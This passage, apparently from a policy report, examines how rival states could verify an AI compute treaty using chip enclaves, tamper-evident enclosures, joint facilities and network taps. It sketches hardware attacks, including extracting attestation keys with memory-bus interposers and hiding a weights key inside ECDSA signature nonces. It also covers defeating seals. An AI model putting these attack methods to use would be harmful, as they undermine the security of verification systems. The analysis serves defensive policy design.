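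A government that can steal the key may not need the company's help. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read the email of US officials. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to include location tracking, but it published no technical evidence of a back door, and nobody has publicly proved that one exists. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain back doors or remote off-switches. News reports in August said that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop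 buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip made for China.

China also had a commercial reason to discourage the purchases, because it wants its companies to buy domestic chips. But its regulator has formally questioned whether someone other than the owner can control NVIDIA's hardware, and China could raise the same objection to a treaty that relied on NVIDIA's root key.

Chinese chip makers have alternatives. Hygon, which began by licensing AMD's Zen design, sells server processors with an enclave feature called CSV. It resembles AMD's SEV but uses Chinese encryption standards, and its certificates trace back to Hygon's own root key. Researchers at Huawei have proposed an enclave for the company's Ascend AI chips. An American verifier would have the same reasons to distrust these keys as a Chinese verifier has to distrust Intel's.

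### A maker in each bloc

One possible solution is to use chips from two makers and accept a result only if enclaves from both approve it. As a thought experiment, not a published result, suppose maker A is in the prover's bloc and maker B is in the verifier's. Each government can obtain its own maker's keys and have that maker sign altered firmware.

The prover can forge A's report but still needs a genuine approval from B. Let a be the chance that the prover can forge A's report and b the chance that it can forge B's. If the two are independent, the prover succeeds with probability

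a × b.

If A cooperates fully, a is 1 and the chance of a false approval is b. Integrity therefore holds even if one maker is compromised, as long as the prover cannot also extract B's key from the machine it holds.

Confidentiality gets worse. Both enclaves need to see the model in order to check the work, and the verifier has only to open one of them. If it can open A's enclave with probability p and B's with probability q, the prover's secrets are exposed with probability

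1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

If B cooperates with its government, q is 1, and it makes no difference how well A built its enclave.

| Arrangement | Who could forge an approval? | Who could open an enclave with a maker's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Maker A alone | The prover | The prover, which might read the verifier's test questions |
| Maker B alone | The verifier; the prover only by attacking the hardware | The verifier, which might read the prover's model |
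| Both must approve | The prover, if it can also attack B's hardware | Either government, through its own maker |

A back door in B's enclave would not be enough for the verifier, since the machine is in the prover's building. The stolen data still have to leave, so the prover could protect itself by physically controlling every output. It would have to look closely at even the smallest messages. AMD's chips sign with ECDSA, a common signature method in which the signer picks a fresh random number k each time. A signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and anyone who knows the private key x and the message digest h can recover k:

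k = (h + r x) / s,

calculated modulo a fixed number n. Altered firmware could choose a k that hides other data. The signatures that AMD uses have room for 384 bits, more than enough for the 256-bit key that protects the model's weights. If B had kept a copy of x, the verifier could recover the weights key from one ordinary-looking report and use it on any encrypted copy of the model that its spies had obtained.

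Using two makers also lets the verifier obstruct the treaty. If the verifier tells B to make the enclave reject honest work, the prover will fail the check even though it complied. A's approval would not prove the prover's innocence, because the prover could have forged it. The two states would need a separate procedure for such disagreements, perhaps rerunning the work on equipment both had inspected.

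The two enclaves may also disagree when no one has cheated, because GPUs from different makers might not reproduce each other's results exactly. The enclaves could easily agree on simpler tasks, such as comparing hashes or adding up logged hours, but these tasks depend on an accurate record of what the GPUs did.

The formula for integrity also assumes independence, which using two makers does not guarantee. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. Someone with influence at TSMC might be able to alter both makers' products. Similar designs can also share mistakes. Hygon's first processors came from the Zen generation in which AMD introduced its faulty microcode check, so they may have inherited the flaw. Because the prover owns both machines, a cheap attack on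 one maker's memory encryption might also work on the other's.

### Sharing the power to certify

The states could add their own signatures to stop a maker from inventing identities for chips that don't exist. A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre equipment, allows different owners to certify a device's identity, each with its own root key. Under a treaty, both states and an international body could inspect a server together, read out its public key and each sign a certificate for that key. The verifier would then reject any chip that had only the maker's signature.

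The parties would have to decide how many signatures to require. If a certificate needs t signatures out of n, then t dishonest signers can certify a false chip, and n − t + 1 can block a genuine one. With two signatures out of three, no party can do either alone, but the international body could help one state cheat the other. If all three must sign, each state is safe from false chips but can halt certification.

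AMD's versioned keys add some work, because a chip needs a new certificate after each firmware update. The parties could ask AMD for the keys of several future versions and sign them in advance. They would rely on AMD to provide the correct keys, but a wrong one would show up when the updated chip produced its first report.

Extra signatures do not help if the maker has kept a copy of a chip's secret, because the certificate for that chip is genuine. They also do not help if the maker signs altered firmware. To block such firmware, the processor itself would have to check for a second signature before running an update, and a treaty partner cannot add that requirement to commercial processors.

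### Open designs

Caliptra, a root of trust developed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, can reduce reliance on the chip maker's keys. A root of trust is the small part of a chip that starts first, checks the other firmware and protects the identity keys. Chip makers can build Caliptra into a larger processor, and anyone can read its design. It can require the machine's owner to sign firmware as well as the maker, although in a treaty the second signature should come from the verifier. It also lets the owner add random data to the chip's secrets after delivery, so that a copy of the secrets made at the factory is no longer enough to reproduce every key.

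OpenTitan, which Google started with the non-profit company lowRISC, is an open design for a complete root-of-trust chip. Its small size makes it easier to examine than a processor with billions of transistors.

Experts from both states could check an open design for mistakes like AMD's use of the example key. But the root of trust is only one part of the machine, and it can correctly measure and report a GPU's firmware even if the GPU's memory protection has a back door. An open design also shows only what the chip is supposed to contain. Baker and colleagues list the remaining steps as research problems: developing well-examined open designs for enclaves and tamper protection, getting leading AI chips to adopt them, and checking a scan of a finished chip against its design. They also warn that states might have to replace AI chips that are not secure enough, which would be expensive for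 a state with 10,000 GPUs installed.

### Identifying chips without the maker's keys

A chip could also generate a secret that the maker has never held. Tiny manufacturing differences cause some memory cells to start up as 0 and others as 1, in a pattern that varies between chips but stays mostly the same each time a given chip starts up. A circuit called a physically unclonable function turns this pattern into a key whenever the chip needs it, so the factory does not have to write the key into fuses or keep a copy.

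This means no one can steal the keys from the maker's records, but the maker still designs the circuit that reads the pattern and could make it leak the result. The chip's owner can also attack the circuit. In 2013 researchers in Berlin used laboratory equipment to produce a second chip with the same start-up pattern as the original. Cankaya does not rely on these circuits as the only protection against counterfeits or tampering.

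GPU fingerprinting uses similar physical differences to recognise a chip without a secret key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose it for checking where chips are, because a prover could extract the keys that such checks normally use. Their method correctly recognised up to 100 per cent of GPUs in what they call small-scale tests.

Memory delays can serve as the fingerprint. A program measures how long each group of processing cores takes to fetch data from each region of the GPU's memory. On one RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, these delays varied by a median of only 0.09 clock cycles during six hours at full load. Their pattern alone distinguished individual chips of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation with 100 per cent accuracy. In a separate run on a B200, 169 internet probes placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all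 11 decoy locations.

A method that scores perfectly in a small test can still make many errors in a large data centre. If it made no mistakes in 100 independent trials, its true error rate could still be almost 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In the example data centre, it could then misidentify up to 300 GPUs, three times as many as a prover would need for a forbidden training run. The fingerprints also have to remain stable for years as the chips age and their temperatures change.

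A prover that controls the measurement software might fake the fingerprint by recording a GPU's pattern once, adding realistic noise and submitting the result while the real GPU does something else. To prevent this, the verifier would need to issue unpredictable challenges and time the answers itself. Even a genuine fingerprint identifies only the chip that answered, not the software running on it, so it could support an attestation but not replace one. It also would not reveal whether the chip has a back door.

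### Changes hidden in the silicon

All these remedies assume that the factory made the chip according to its design. The state back door that Ansari fears most is one planted before the chip leaves the factory, and many companies have an opportunity to plant one. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) explains that most chip designers no longer have factories and depend on foreign ones, especially for the most advanced chips. It rates how severe the threat of a hidden circuit, or hardware trojan, becomes when several parties in the supply chain collude. Under a treaty, a government could organise that collusion among its own companies.

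Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a trojan. Manufacturers test whether a chip does what its designers intended, and a chip can pass every such test while also doing something else, such as revealing its key after receiving a particular sequence of data.

Closer inspection can destroy the chip. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes from people who want enclaves for blockchain systems, assumes that it always does. The verifier can then examine only a sample and must judge the remaining chips from it. If 100 of the 10,000 GPUs in the example contain a trojan, the verifier must destroy about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. If the whole production run contains it, one chip is enough. In both cases the inspectors have to recognise the trojan, which they might not do if it consists only of altered dopants.

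In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examine possible attacks from design through manufacture and evaluate the known countermeasures. They find that no single technique is sufficient and recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. Neutral authorities would carry out the verification, and companies would share manufacturing data in ways that protect their trade secrets.

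This could work for a small number of specialised chips that both states help to make and inspect. It is a much larger task for ordinary AI hardware, where the verifier depends on thousands of complex processors and GPUs. The makers would have to reveal designs and production steps they now keep secret. A neutral authority would also need access to TSMC's factories, whose location in Taiwan would complicate any arrangement between the United States and China.

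In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the work of Ilhan and colleagues. They point to malicious design blocks bought from other companies, altered dopants and silicon swapped during packaging, none of which a software update can repair once a data centre has installed the chips. They therefore propose monitoring equipment that does not require either state to trust a processor supplied by the other.

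## Can commercial enclaves be hardened for treaty use?

States could fix the conditions that make commercial enclaves unsafe in a prover's possession, rather than accept the enclaves as they are or discard them. The least demanding fixes leave the chips unchanged and restrict who has physical access to them. The most demanding require new processors and GPUs.

### Guards and cameras around unchanged chips

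A cloud customer assumes that someone trustworthy keeps intruders away from the servers. In the example data centre, the prover has that job, so the verifier cannot rely on the same assumption. The verifier could post guards or cameras at the 1,250 servers so that nobody can fit an interposer to a memory slot unseen. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes a similar approach, which would extend attestation from single chips to a whole data centre and add access controls that outsiders can verify, along with tamper-evident cameras that third parties can view.

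The guards would not need to be chip experts. In Cankaya's system, guarding and inspection only have to ensure that the devices are installed and wired correctly. Baker and colleagues note that data centres already have security cameras, and that inspectors could check treaty cameras on site, as they do with the IAEA's. They also suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of inspecting a building during construction to rule out hidden rooms.

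Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe inspections that would be intensive at first, as inspectors confirmed that the hardware and its connections matched the prover's declaration. Inspectors would later return when the prover wanted to replace equipment, when the verifier demanded a visit, and at random. Between visits, cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors would monitor for anyone opening a server.

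Occasional visits would not be enough, because the published TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes. Ansari cites two assessments to show how much harder continuous monitoring is. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to periodic inspections of data centres. Brundage and colleagues describe a much stricter audit that they judge not yet feasible, with short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception.

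The verifier could reduce the burden by sending each piece of hardware a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, as Harack and colleagues suggest. The prover has to switch a server off and remove a memory module to fit an interposer, so the challenges would go unanswered. The verifier could then require an inspector to attend whenever a server goes down. If one server in 100 needed repair each month, inspectors would attend 12 or 13 openings a month.

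The challenges work only if the prover has not already copied the key, because another computer with a copy could answer them. A verifier could ask for new processors, which inspectors would pick at random from the maker's stock and watch the prover install. The published attacks extracted attestation keys from processors, not GPUs, so replacing about 2,500 processors (two per server) would address those attacks and leave the 10,000 GPUs in place. Replacement would not help if the maker had kept copies of the keys for its government.

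Harack and colleagues argue that most methods of revealing tampering don't compromise the prover's security, because a camera can record someone opening a server without recording what the chips compute. However, they cite evidence that readings of a GPU's power use, taken 1,000 times a second, can expose data even from an enclave. Sound recordings with exact timestamps could also reveal where a military data centre is. A prover might therefore accept cameras pointed at its server racks but refuse detailed power measurements.

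Baker and colleagues class cameras as a supplement, their category for methods with a narrow scope or known workarounds. They also expect physical attacks to need accomplices, any of whom might talk to the verifier. A prover would need more accomplices to attack its servers under guard than in private.

### Enclosures that reveal or resist an intrusion

Seals could reduce the need for constant watching. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), from the FlexHEG project, recommends adapting existing seals and camera systems to AI chips already in use. Its companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), expects tamper-evident enclosures to be quicker and simpler to build than tamper-responding ones, because they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. The companion report acknowledges that some Cold War seals can apparently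 be defeated, but argues that a prover would struggle to defeat the seals on a large fraction of its accelerators without being noticed.

A large fraction is more than the prover needs. To disguise a forbidden run on 100 GPUs, it has to tamper with 13 servers out of 1,250. Let x be the share of servers whose seals the inspectors examine, and d the chance that they recognise a seal that someone has broken and repaired. They catch at least one of the 13 with a probability of roughly

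1 − (1 − dx)¹³.

If the inspectors recognise every repaired seal, they must examine about 260 servers for a 95 per cent chance of detection. If they recognise half, they must examine about 515. If they recognise only one in ten, examining all 1,250 gives them a 75 per cent chance. That chance is lower if the prover has rehearsed a single method that works equally well on every seal.

A typical tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the hardware with a fine conductive mesh, and a circuit inside erases the keys if someone cuts or drills through the mesh. This would let the verifier assume that the keys stay secret even while the owner physically attacks the machine.

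*Technical Options* also describes a version in which the mesh supplies the key, much as a physically unclonable function does on a chip. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, so the enclosure can no longer produce the key. This design needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in milliseconds. The report therefore suggests designers might have to combine both methods.

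An enclosure with its own key could also help with chips that the prover owned before the treaty. Both states could watch the enclosure being fitted, record its new key and accept only reports signed with that key. A copy of the chip's old key would then be useless by itself. The enclosure would need a small processor to countersign the server's reports, and both states would have to trust that processor.

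The designers must also decide how much to enclose. If they enclose only a chip, everything that leaves the chip still needs strong encryption, including the data it sends to separate memory modules. An enclosure around the whole server also covers the memory bus, so the weak encryption there matters much less. A larger enclosure protects more of the cables between GPUs, but technicians have to open it more often. If each GPU had a 1 per cent chance of needing repair in a given month, an eight-GPU server would need opening in about 8 per cent of months, and a 72-GPU rack in about 52 per cent.

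Cankaya and colleagues list Happel's (2026) work on tamper-proof enclosures for AI accelerators among the proposed solutions but report no tests of it. The best evidence about tamper-responding products comes from outside the AI accelerator market.

### The precedent of hardware security modules

Some commercial products are already designed to resist attacks by their owners. One example is the hardware security module, which stores an organisation's most valuable keys, such as those a bank uses to check card PINs. It signs or decrypts data on request but does not release the keys. At level 4, the highest grade in the US standard FIPS 140, a module must detect attempts to penetrate its casing from any direction and respond by erasing its secrets. It must also cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures, which attackers use to cause errors.

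*Technical Options* counts four level 4 devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM model. The devices show that makers will design against physical attackers if customers pay for it. They are weaker evidence that the protection would hold against a state, because the makers publish little about how it works and outsiders have few ways to judge it.

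An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed was more pessimistic and said that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module they obtained. Baker and colleagues add that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a small component for storing keys, despite its high security certification. These remarks cover products of many grades, so they do not show that the four level 4 devices are weak. But they suggest that a certificate is a poor substitute for independent attacks. A Chinese verifier might also give little weight to an American certificate.

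The method is hard to extend to AI hardware because of heat. A security module does a modest amount of computing, so it stays cool enough to wrap in mesh and resin. One H100 can draw 700 watts, so eight can give off 5.6 kilowatts, before counting the server's other parts. Air or liquid has to carry that heat out through the casing, and an attacker might push a probe through any vent or pipe. Fast data cables also have to pass through the casing.

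Heat and vibration could also set off the sensors when no one has touched the server. If each of the 1,250 enclosures raised a false alarm once every ten years, the data centre would have 125 a year, or about one every three days. Each alarm would erase a server's keys, and both states would have to inspect and register the server again. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce false alarms but also make it easier for an attacker to tamper with a server without setting them off.

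A smaller enclosure around only the main processors and their memory might be more practical. It would be easier to cool, and it would cover the wiring that the published interposer attacks used. The GPUs would remain outside, so the verifier would still depend on NVIDIA's defences to protect them.

### Memory that an observer cannot recognise or rewind

Current memory encryption lets an observer recognise repeated data and lets an attacker restore old blocks. Chip makers could fix these weaknesses separately, but the costs would be very different.

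To stop an observer from recognising repeated data, the processor could mix a fresh random value r into each write:

C = E(K, a, r, P).

It would store the random value r beside the encrypted block so it could decrypt the block later. An 8-byte value for each 64-byte block would take up one-eighth more memory. This randomization would probably have stopped WireTap and TEE.fail. It would not stop replay, because an attacker could restore an old block together with its random value and authentication code.

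Preventing replay requires something like the tree of counters that Intel removed from SGX. Suppose each 64-byte block has an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte authentication code, and each group of eight counters has a counter one level up. The codes take up one-eighth of the size of the data. The counters take up

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7.

Together they add about 27 per cent, so protecting a terabyte of data takes roughly another 270 gigabytes.

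Putting more counters in each node makes the tree smaller and shallower. A 64-byte node can hold 64 counters of 7 bits each plus one shared 64-bit counter, which fills its 512 bits. Covering a terabyte would take six levels instead of 12, and the counters would add less than 2 per cent to memory use. But a 7-bit counter runs out after 128 writes. The processor must then advance the shared counter and re-encrypt all 64 blocks beneath it, which slows programs that keep writing to the same places.

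Makers could limit the overhead by fully protecting only a small region of memory, much as early SGX did. That region could hold the attestation keys and the treaty log's running totals. The operating system and the inference program would not fit, so a prover might still alter the program that supplies the totals.

Full protection would restore the assumption that someone with a device on the memory bus can neither read the data nor change it undetected. The verifier could then rely on the records, and the prover could send its model to a machine outside its control with less fear of theft. But full protection requires new processors, and it doesn't address side channels inside the chip or the maker's own keys.

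### A security module inside the AI chip

Intel's enclaves handle their certification key in main memory, where the TEE.fail attack could reach it. Chipmakers could instead keep such keys in a dedicated security module on the chip with its own small memory. AMD already has a separate security processor, but the EPYC Milan attack shows that this separation protects keys only if the processor's own code is secure.

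The security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed often favoured dedicated modules because they are simpler to secure. NVIDIA's GPUs lack such a module and rely instead on a "GPU System Processor" with broader duties. *Technical Options* says that this processor has full access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. A flaw in this processor could therefore expose much more than a key. However, the same report says that NVIDIA appears to have formally verified the security code on its chips' small built-in processors, meaning it has mathematically proved that the code has certain properties.

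Persuading chipmakers to put time into security and give up performance for it is harder than finding space on the chip. Ansari describes a design by Petrie for circuits that check signed licences, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand copies would use less than half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. But another of Baker and colleagues' interviewees called it "very difficult" to convince hardware companies to accept slower chips for the sake of security.

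A module would protect the signing key from someone watching the memory bus, but not the rest of the enclave. If the prover altered the inference program in memory after launch, the module would still sign the measurement taken before the change. The verifier would need both the module and stronger memory protection, in the processors as well as the GPUs.

A purpose-built module could also help with completeness, which commercial enclaves were not designed to prove. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that can only go up and that advances on every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. The verifier could read the counter at each inspection, and any increase would reveal unapproved use. At 2 billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter would return to zero in about two seconds, but a 64-bit counter would last about 290 years. This would work only if the prover could not reset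 the counter and the approved firmware recorded everything else the chip did.

### A data centre that both sides guard

The states could put some machines where neither side has sole control, instead of trying to make them safe in their owner's possession. Baker and colleagues call such a facility a trusted cluster and describe it as a room within a room. The verifier supplies the chips, guards them in the inner room and operates them, because it fears falsified results. The prover controls the outer room because it fears theft. Its guards search people on the way out, restrict outgoing messages and supervise the operators. The prover may also need a large Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

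The cluster could rerun a sample of the prover's declared jobs or test the prover's models, and release only the results. A guard might still take a bribe, but Baker and colleagues point out that the prover already runs this risk in its own data centres.

Harack and colleagues propose a similar facility on neutral territory, which the states would build, maintain and guard together. The prover's data centre would hash its models, code and data as it used them. The prover would later send the encrypted originals to the neutral site, where enclaves would check that they matched the hashes and followed the rules. The states could encrypt the files with a key from each side, so that neither could open them alone in transit. In one variant, the prover can't use a newly trained model until the model passes the checks and the verifier hands over its key, which gives the prover a strong reason to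 resolve any doubts.

This arrangement restores the most important commercial assumption, that people with physical access to the machine are not free to attack it. To ensure this, a cloud company guards its building against outsiders and its own staff, while here each state's guards watch the other's. An ordinary enclave would then face roughly the threats its maker designed it for, mainly hostile software and individual insiders. In Baker and colleagues' version, the enclave would matter even less, since the guards already keep the prover away from the chips and keep the secrets inside the building.

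The chip maker would still have influence, because a hidden flaw in the chips could falsify results and the verifier may need the prover's own type of chip to reproduce the prover's outputs. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover could convert its code to run on hardware the verifier trusts, so that the two sets of results could be compared. The verifier could also emulate the prover's chip in software, but an interviewee estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computation. At that rate, comparable hardware would need more than a year to reproduce one hour of a GPU's work.

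A joint facility also handles only the checking. With 100 GPUs, it could rerun about 1 per cent of the work done by the 10,000 GPUs in the example. It could not show that the prover had declared all of its work, and the hashes would still come from machines in the prover's building. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that both states inspect and continuously monitor the hardware in that building too, so the states would still bear the cost of guarding 1,250 servers.

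Harack and colleagues also warn that no civilian AI data centre is thought to withstand serious attacks by a capable state, and that reaching that level would take years of sustained effort. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It describes purpose-built facilities that would protect models from advanced state attackers by strictly separating their systems, letting data pass only one way through certain links, and mathematically verifying designs. It says these facilities "can be built today with proven technologies". But they are meant to protect an owner from outsiders, whereas a treaty facility would need to protect the prover in the same way while also having the verifier's guards inside.

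### Are the flaws fixable?

Gloria Z is optimistic, calling the security problems of enclaves "numerous and fixable". On this view, a long list of published attacks is normal for complex systems under scrutiny, and years of testing can build confidence. Companies that sell private AI services would pay for part of the work, including developing enclaves that span many GPUs and software that outsiders can audit.

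Baker and colleagues call the hardware problems of on-chip verification "severe" and "unsolved". They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. They argue that the difficulty is partly inherent, because when one chip both runs and verifies AI workloads, its maker may have to delay or redesign the whole product to improve the verification. They expect that without a major effort, on-chip methods will have flaws that a prover can exploit and nobody can fix.

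The two positions are closer than these phrases suggest. Gloria Z sorts the problems by difficulty and puts physical and side-channel attacks among those with known solutions, while open chip designs and slower but safer products need more money and willingness. There is no settled design for dealing with the maker's control of the keys or for ensuring that declarations are complete. Baker and colleagues accept that existing features may be secure enough, and that a longer programme could replace the weak chips.

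The practical difference between them is whether the market will pay for the repairs a treaty needs. Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little from resisting extreme attackers, and warns that firms under pressure may neglect updates or leave signature checks empty. Customers who want private AI would probably pay for complete measurements and sound software, since faults there can expose them to ordinary attackers. The chipmakers' replies to TEE.fail suggest that customers have not yet paid for protection against the owner of the building that houses the chips.

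The iPhone offers some support for the optimists, because its owner is often the one trying to break its restrictions. Baker and colleagues quote an assessment that people could commonly break them in the early to mid-2010s. By 2024, publicly known methods worked only on phones whose software was several years out of date. Apple had a commercial reason to resist its own customers, and its defences improved. But we can infer little from this about methods that states keep secret, or about attackers with laboratory equipment.

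The incentives for finding flaws are also weak. Baker and colleagues found that companies rarely offered more than $100,000 for even a critical hardware flaw, and that NVIDIA had no reward programme at all. A top-class state operation has a budget of $1 billion, 10,000 times as much as a $100,000 reward. Harack and colleagues suggest that states publish open designs for verification equipment and offer large prizes to anyone who breaks them.

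Governments could supply some of the missing demand. Baker and colleagues note that a secure hypervisor and operating system for AI would also help protect model weights from theft, a protection many governments already want. That demand would fund the parts of the system that protect a prover's secrets. The parts that stop the prover from forging evidence would have no such customer until there was a treaty or the prospect of one.

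### The price and the timetable

Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost of replacing insecure chips by citing an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. At $30,000 per H100, replacing that many would cost $120 billion. At the same price, the 10,000 GPUs in the example would cost $300 million.

The figure shows the scale of the problem, but it is not a forecast. It leaves out installation, lost working time and chips sold since 2023. It also counts the full price of chips that their owners would replace anyway. If a GPU lasted five years and the treaty required replacing it two years early, the added cost would be about two-fifths of the price, or $48 billion for 4 million GPUs. If the flaw were only in the main processors, as with the interposer attacks, the states could keep the GPUs.

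The published time estimates differ partly because they cover different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| As little as several months (Harack and colleagues) | Separate monitoring devices outside the AI chips | A focused effort, with no need for the most advanced chip factories |
| A few years (Harack and colleagues) | A system to verify rules on data-centre computing | Serious investment and political will; existing enclaves or new network equipment |
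| Several years (Harack and colleagues) | New features inside AI chips, in a meaningful share of the world's stock | A workable and politically acceptable design, probably with the makers' help |
| 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more years (Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari) | Chips that meter their own computing | Development by leading chip firms, followed by gradual deployment |
| Several years (the FlexHEG designers, cited by Ansari) | High physical security for a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Early versions may offer weaker protection |

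Aarne and colleagues' two stages would take five and a half to eight years in total, so a programme that began in late 2026 would reach wide use between 2032 and 2034. Their estimate is for metering, but stronger memory encryption and a built-in security module would also need new chips, which would have to spread in the same way. The four years of deployment presumably allow data centres to replace old chips at roughly the normal pace. States could shorten that stage by paying for early replacement, but they would still have to wait for the new chips to be designed.

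None of these estimates includes the time rival states would need to agree on a design and convince themselves that the factory had followed it. Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two advanced chips are identical. They think states may have to make such chips together, which chipmakers and their governments would resist.

Waiting for better hardware could also make rules harder to impose. Ansari argues that governments can impose hardware rules most easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this period may last about as long as the development would take. *Technical Options* suggests using existing enclaves in international agreements while better hardware is developed, backed by tamper evidence, intelligence agencies and additional sensors. Guards and a joint facility could make this use safer. The verifier would still need evidence from outside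 the chips, because a prover that got past the guards could attack the same memory bus with the same inexpensive equipment until the new hardware arrived.

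## What would a verification system look like if neither side had to trust the other's chips?

Since the early 1990s, nuclear arms controllers have looked for a way to inspect a warhead without learning how it works. A future treaty may require an inspector to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. A radiation detector can help, because the plutonium or enriched uranium in a warhead emits a characteristic pattern of gamma rays and neutrons. But the pattern also reveals details of the weapon's design, which nuclear states keep secret.

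### How arms controllers tried to build a trusted detector

For warhead inspections, arms controllers usually propose an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead, analyses the result internally and displays only "pass" or "fail". As Kütt and Glaser explain in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), both sides have to trust the same device, for opposite reasons. The host, which owns the warhead, needs to know that the device cannot leak the measurement, even when it malfunctions (certification). The inspector needs to know that the host has not hidden a switch that turns a fail into a pass (authentication). An enclave in a treaty data centre would have to meet the same two demands, with the prover as host and the verifier as inspector.

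The demands conflict in practice. An inspector may want to take the device apart after the inspection, but a host does not want outsiders handling electronics that have just recorded a warhead's secrets. Designers tried to ease the conflict by keeping the devices simple, but most of them ended up with complex ones. One American system used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser conclude that after almost thirty years of work, no device had satisfied both sides.

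The UK and Norway began a joint project in 2007, the first to include a state without nuclear weapons. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the state that dismantles a weapon and the UK supplying the inspectors. Their first device detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material, and they designed another to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. They published the circuit diagrams and software so anyone could examine them. The project showed that two governments could design such a device together, but the cobalt exercise put no real warhead secrets at risk, and the plutonium device used a modern commercial microcontroller whose inner workings both sides had to trust.

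Kütt and Glaser built their detector around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, and hobbyists have photographed the chip and mapped its entire circuit. A processor this limited leaves little room for hidden software, and when it was designed in the 1970s, nobody had a reason to sabotage it for an inspection system that did not yet exist.

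The detector sorts about 262,000 gamma rays by energy and groups them into 12 bins. It then compares the count in each bin, Mᵢ, with the count Tᵢ from a trusted reference warhead:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ.

The two objects match if the total is below a limit that the states would agree on in advance. In tests with laboratory radiation sources, the device could detect subtle differences in two to three minutes. Inspectors would still have to check the two new circuit boards that connect the detector to the computer, because the argument from age covers only the old parts.

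Old processors cannot solve the AI problem in the same way. A single 100-gigabit-per-second network link delivers 12,500 bytes in each clock cycle of a 6502. The processor could compare two hashes, but it is far too slow to hash the traffic, let alone rerun an AI model.

Other researchers removed the electronics from the sensitive part of the measurement. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, used neutrons and detectors made of tiny superheated droplets to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, give the reason for avoiding electronics: an attacker can alter hardware below the level of the transistor and extract its keys. Cankaya quotes a 2016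 PNAS article that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Verifying an AI treaty requires electronics because the treaty limits computing. Cankaya therefore advises researchers to give up on processors that both rivals trust and instead let each state bring its own.

### One request, from the user to the audit

In Cankaya's system, the prover's GPUs sit in groups called pods. The example data centre would have 40 pods of 250 GPUs each. A pod can communicate with the outside world only over links fitted with a network tap, a device that copies or hashes the traffic. The verifier relies on the taps, and the prover keeps a copy of everything that passes through them.

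Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question.

1. The question enters the pod, and the answer leaves over the same link. Both pass the tap in one stream of bytes, mixed with file transfers, administrators' logins and other users' traffic.
2. The tap hashes the stream in groups of packets. Its fixed circuits run no software, and they do not work out which bytes belong to which request.
3. The tap sends the hashes out by optical fibre. A glass splitter divides the light, so both states receive the same hashes. Each state records when they arrive, because a timestamp from the tap could hide a message in its last digits.
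4. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and checks that the results match. It keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest stating which hashes belong to which request or file.
5. Later, the verifier picks a random sample of hashes and sends the list over a one-way link to an isolated room inside the data centre.
6. The prover delivers the original traffic for those hashes, along with the model and the settings it used. Each state's own computer in the room hashes the traffic again and reassembles the question and answer.
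7. Each computer reruns the model on the question and compares its output with the recorded answer. It also checks whether the model is on the approved list and whether the treaty permits the use.
8. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves the room and another splitter shows it to both states. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the states investigate.

When the computers find no problem, the result may be only the list of hashes the verifier asked about. The user's question and the model's weights never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Cankaya recommends at least three computers in the room, including one from a third party, and estimates that they might fit into three server racks.

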